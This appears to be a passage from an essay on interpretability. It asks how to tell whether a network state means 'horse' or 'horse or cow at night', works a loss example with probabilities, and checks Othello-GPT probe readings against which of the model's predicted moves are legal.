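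The dialogue discusses another approach, asking what training optimised a state to do, although one of its two speakers isn't sure it is right. One reader replied that looking at the predictions the state leads to is enough. If a network responds to a cow at night and then confidently predicts what a horse would look like in better light, it has made a mistake. If it predicts that the animal might be either, the state may mean "horse or cow at night".

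This test works best when a network is overconfident. Suppose a state occurs for 90 horses and 10 cows, and the network has to predict a neigh or a moo. If it always gives a neigh a probability of 0.99, its average loss is 0.68 bits. A probability of 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.47 bits, so training should push the network towards 0.9. But a network that represented "horse" and allowed for its own errors would also give a neigh a probability of 0.9. Once the network is well trained, its predictions may no longer show which of the two contents the state has.

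In Othello-GPT, we can sometimes tell the model's mistakes from the probe's. Suppose a probe reads a disc as the current player's when, under the rules, it is the opponent's. If the model then predicts a move that would be legal only on the misread board, the model probably has the disc wrong. If it predicts a move that is legal only on the correct board, the probe is more likely to be wrong. The probes misread about one square per board, but 99.99 percent of the predicted moves were legal, so few of the misreadings can have been model errors that led to illegal moves. This test relies on more than correlation, because we assume that the model's states are supposed to fit the board that the rules produce. We assume this because the model learned from legal games.
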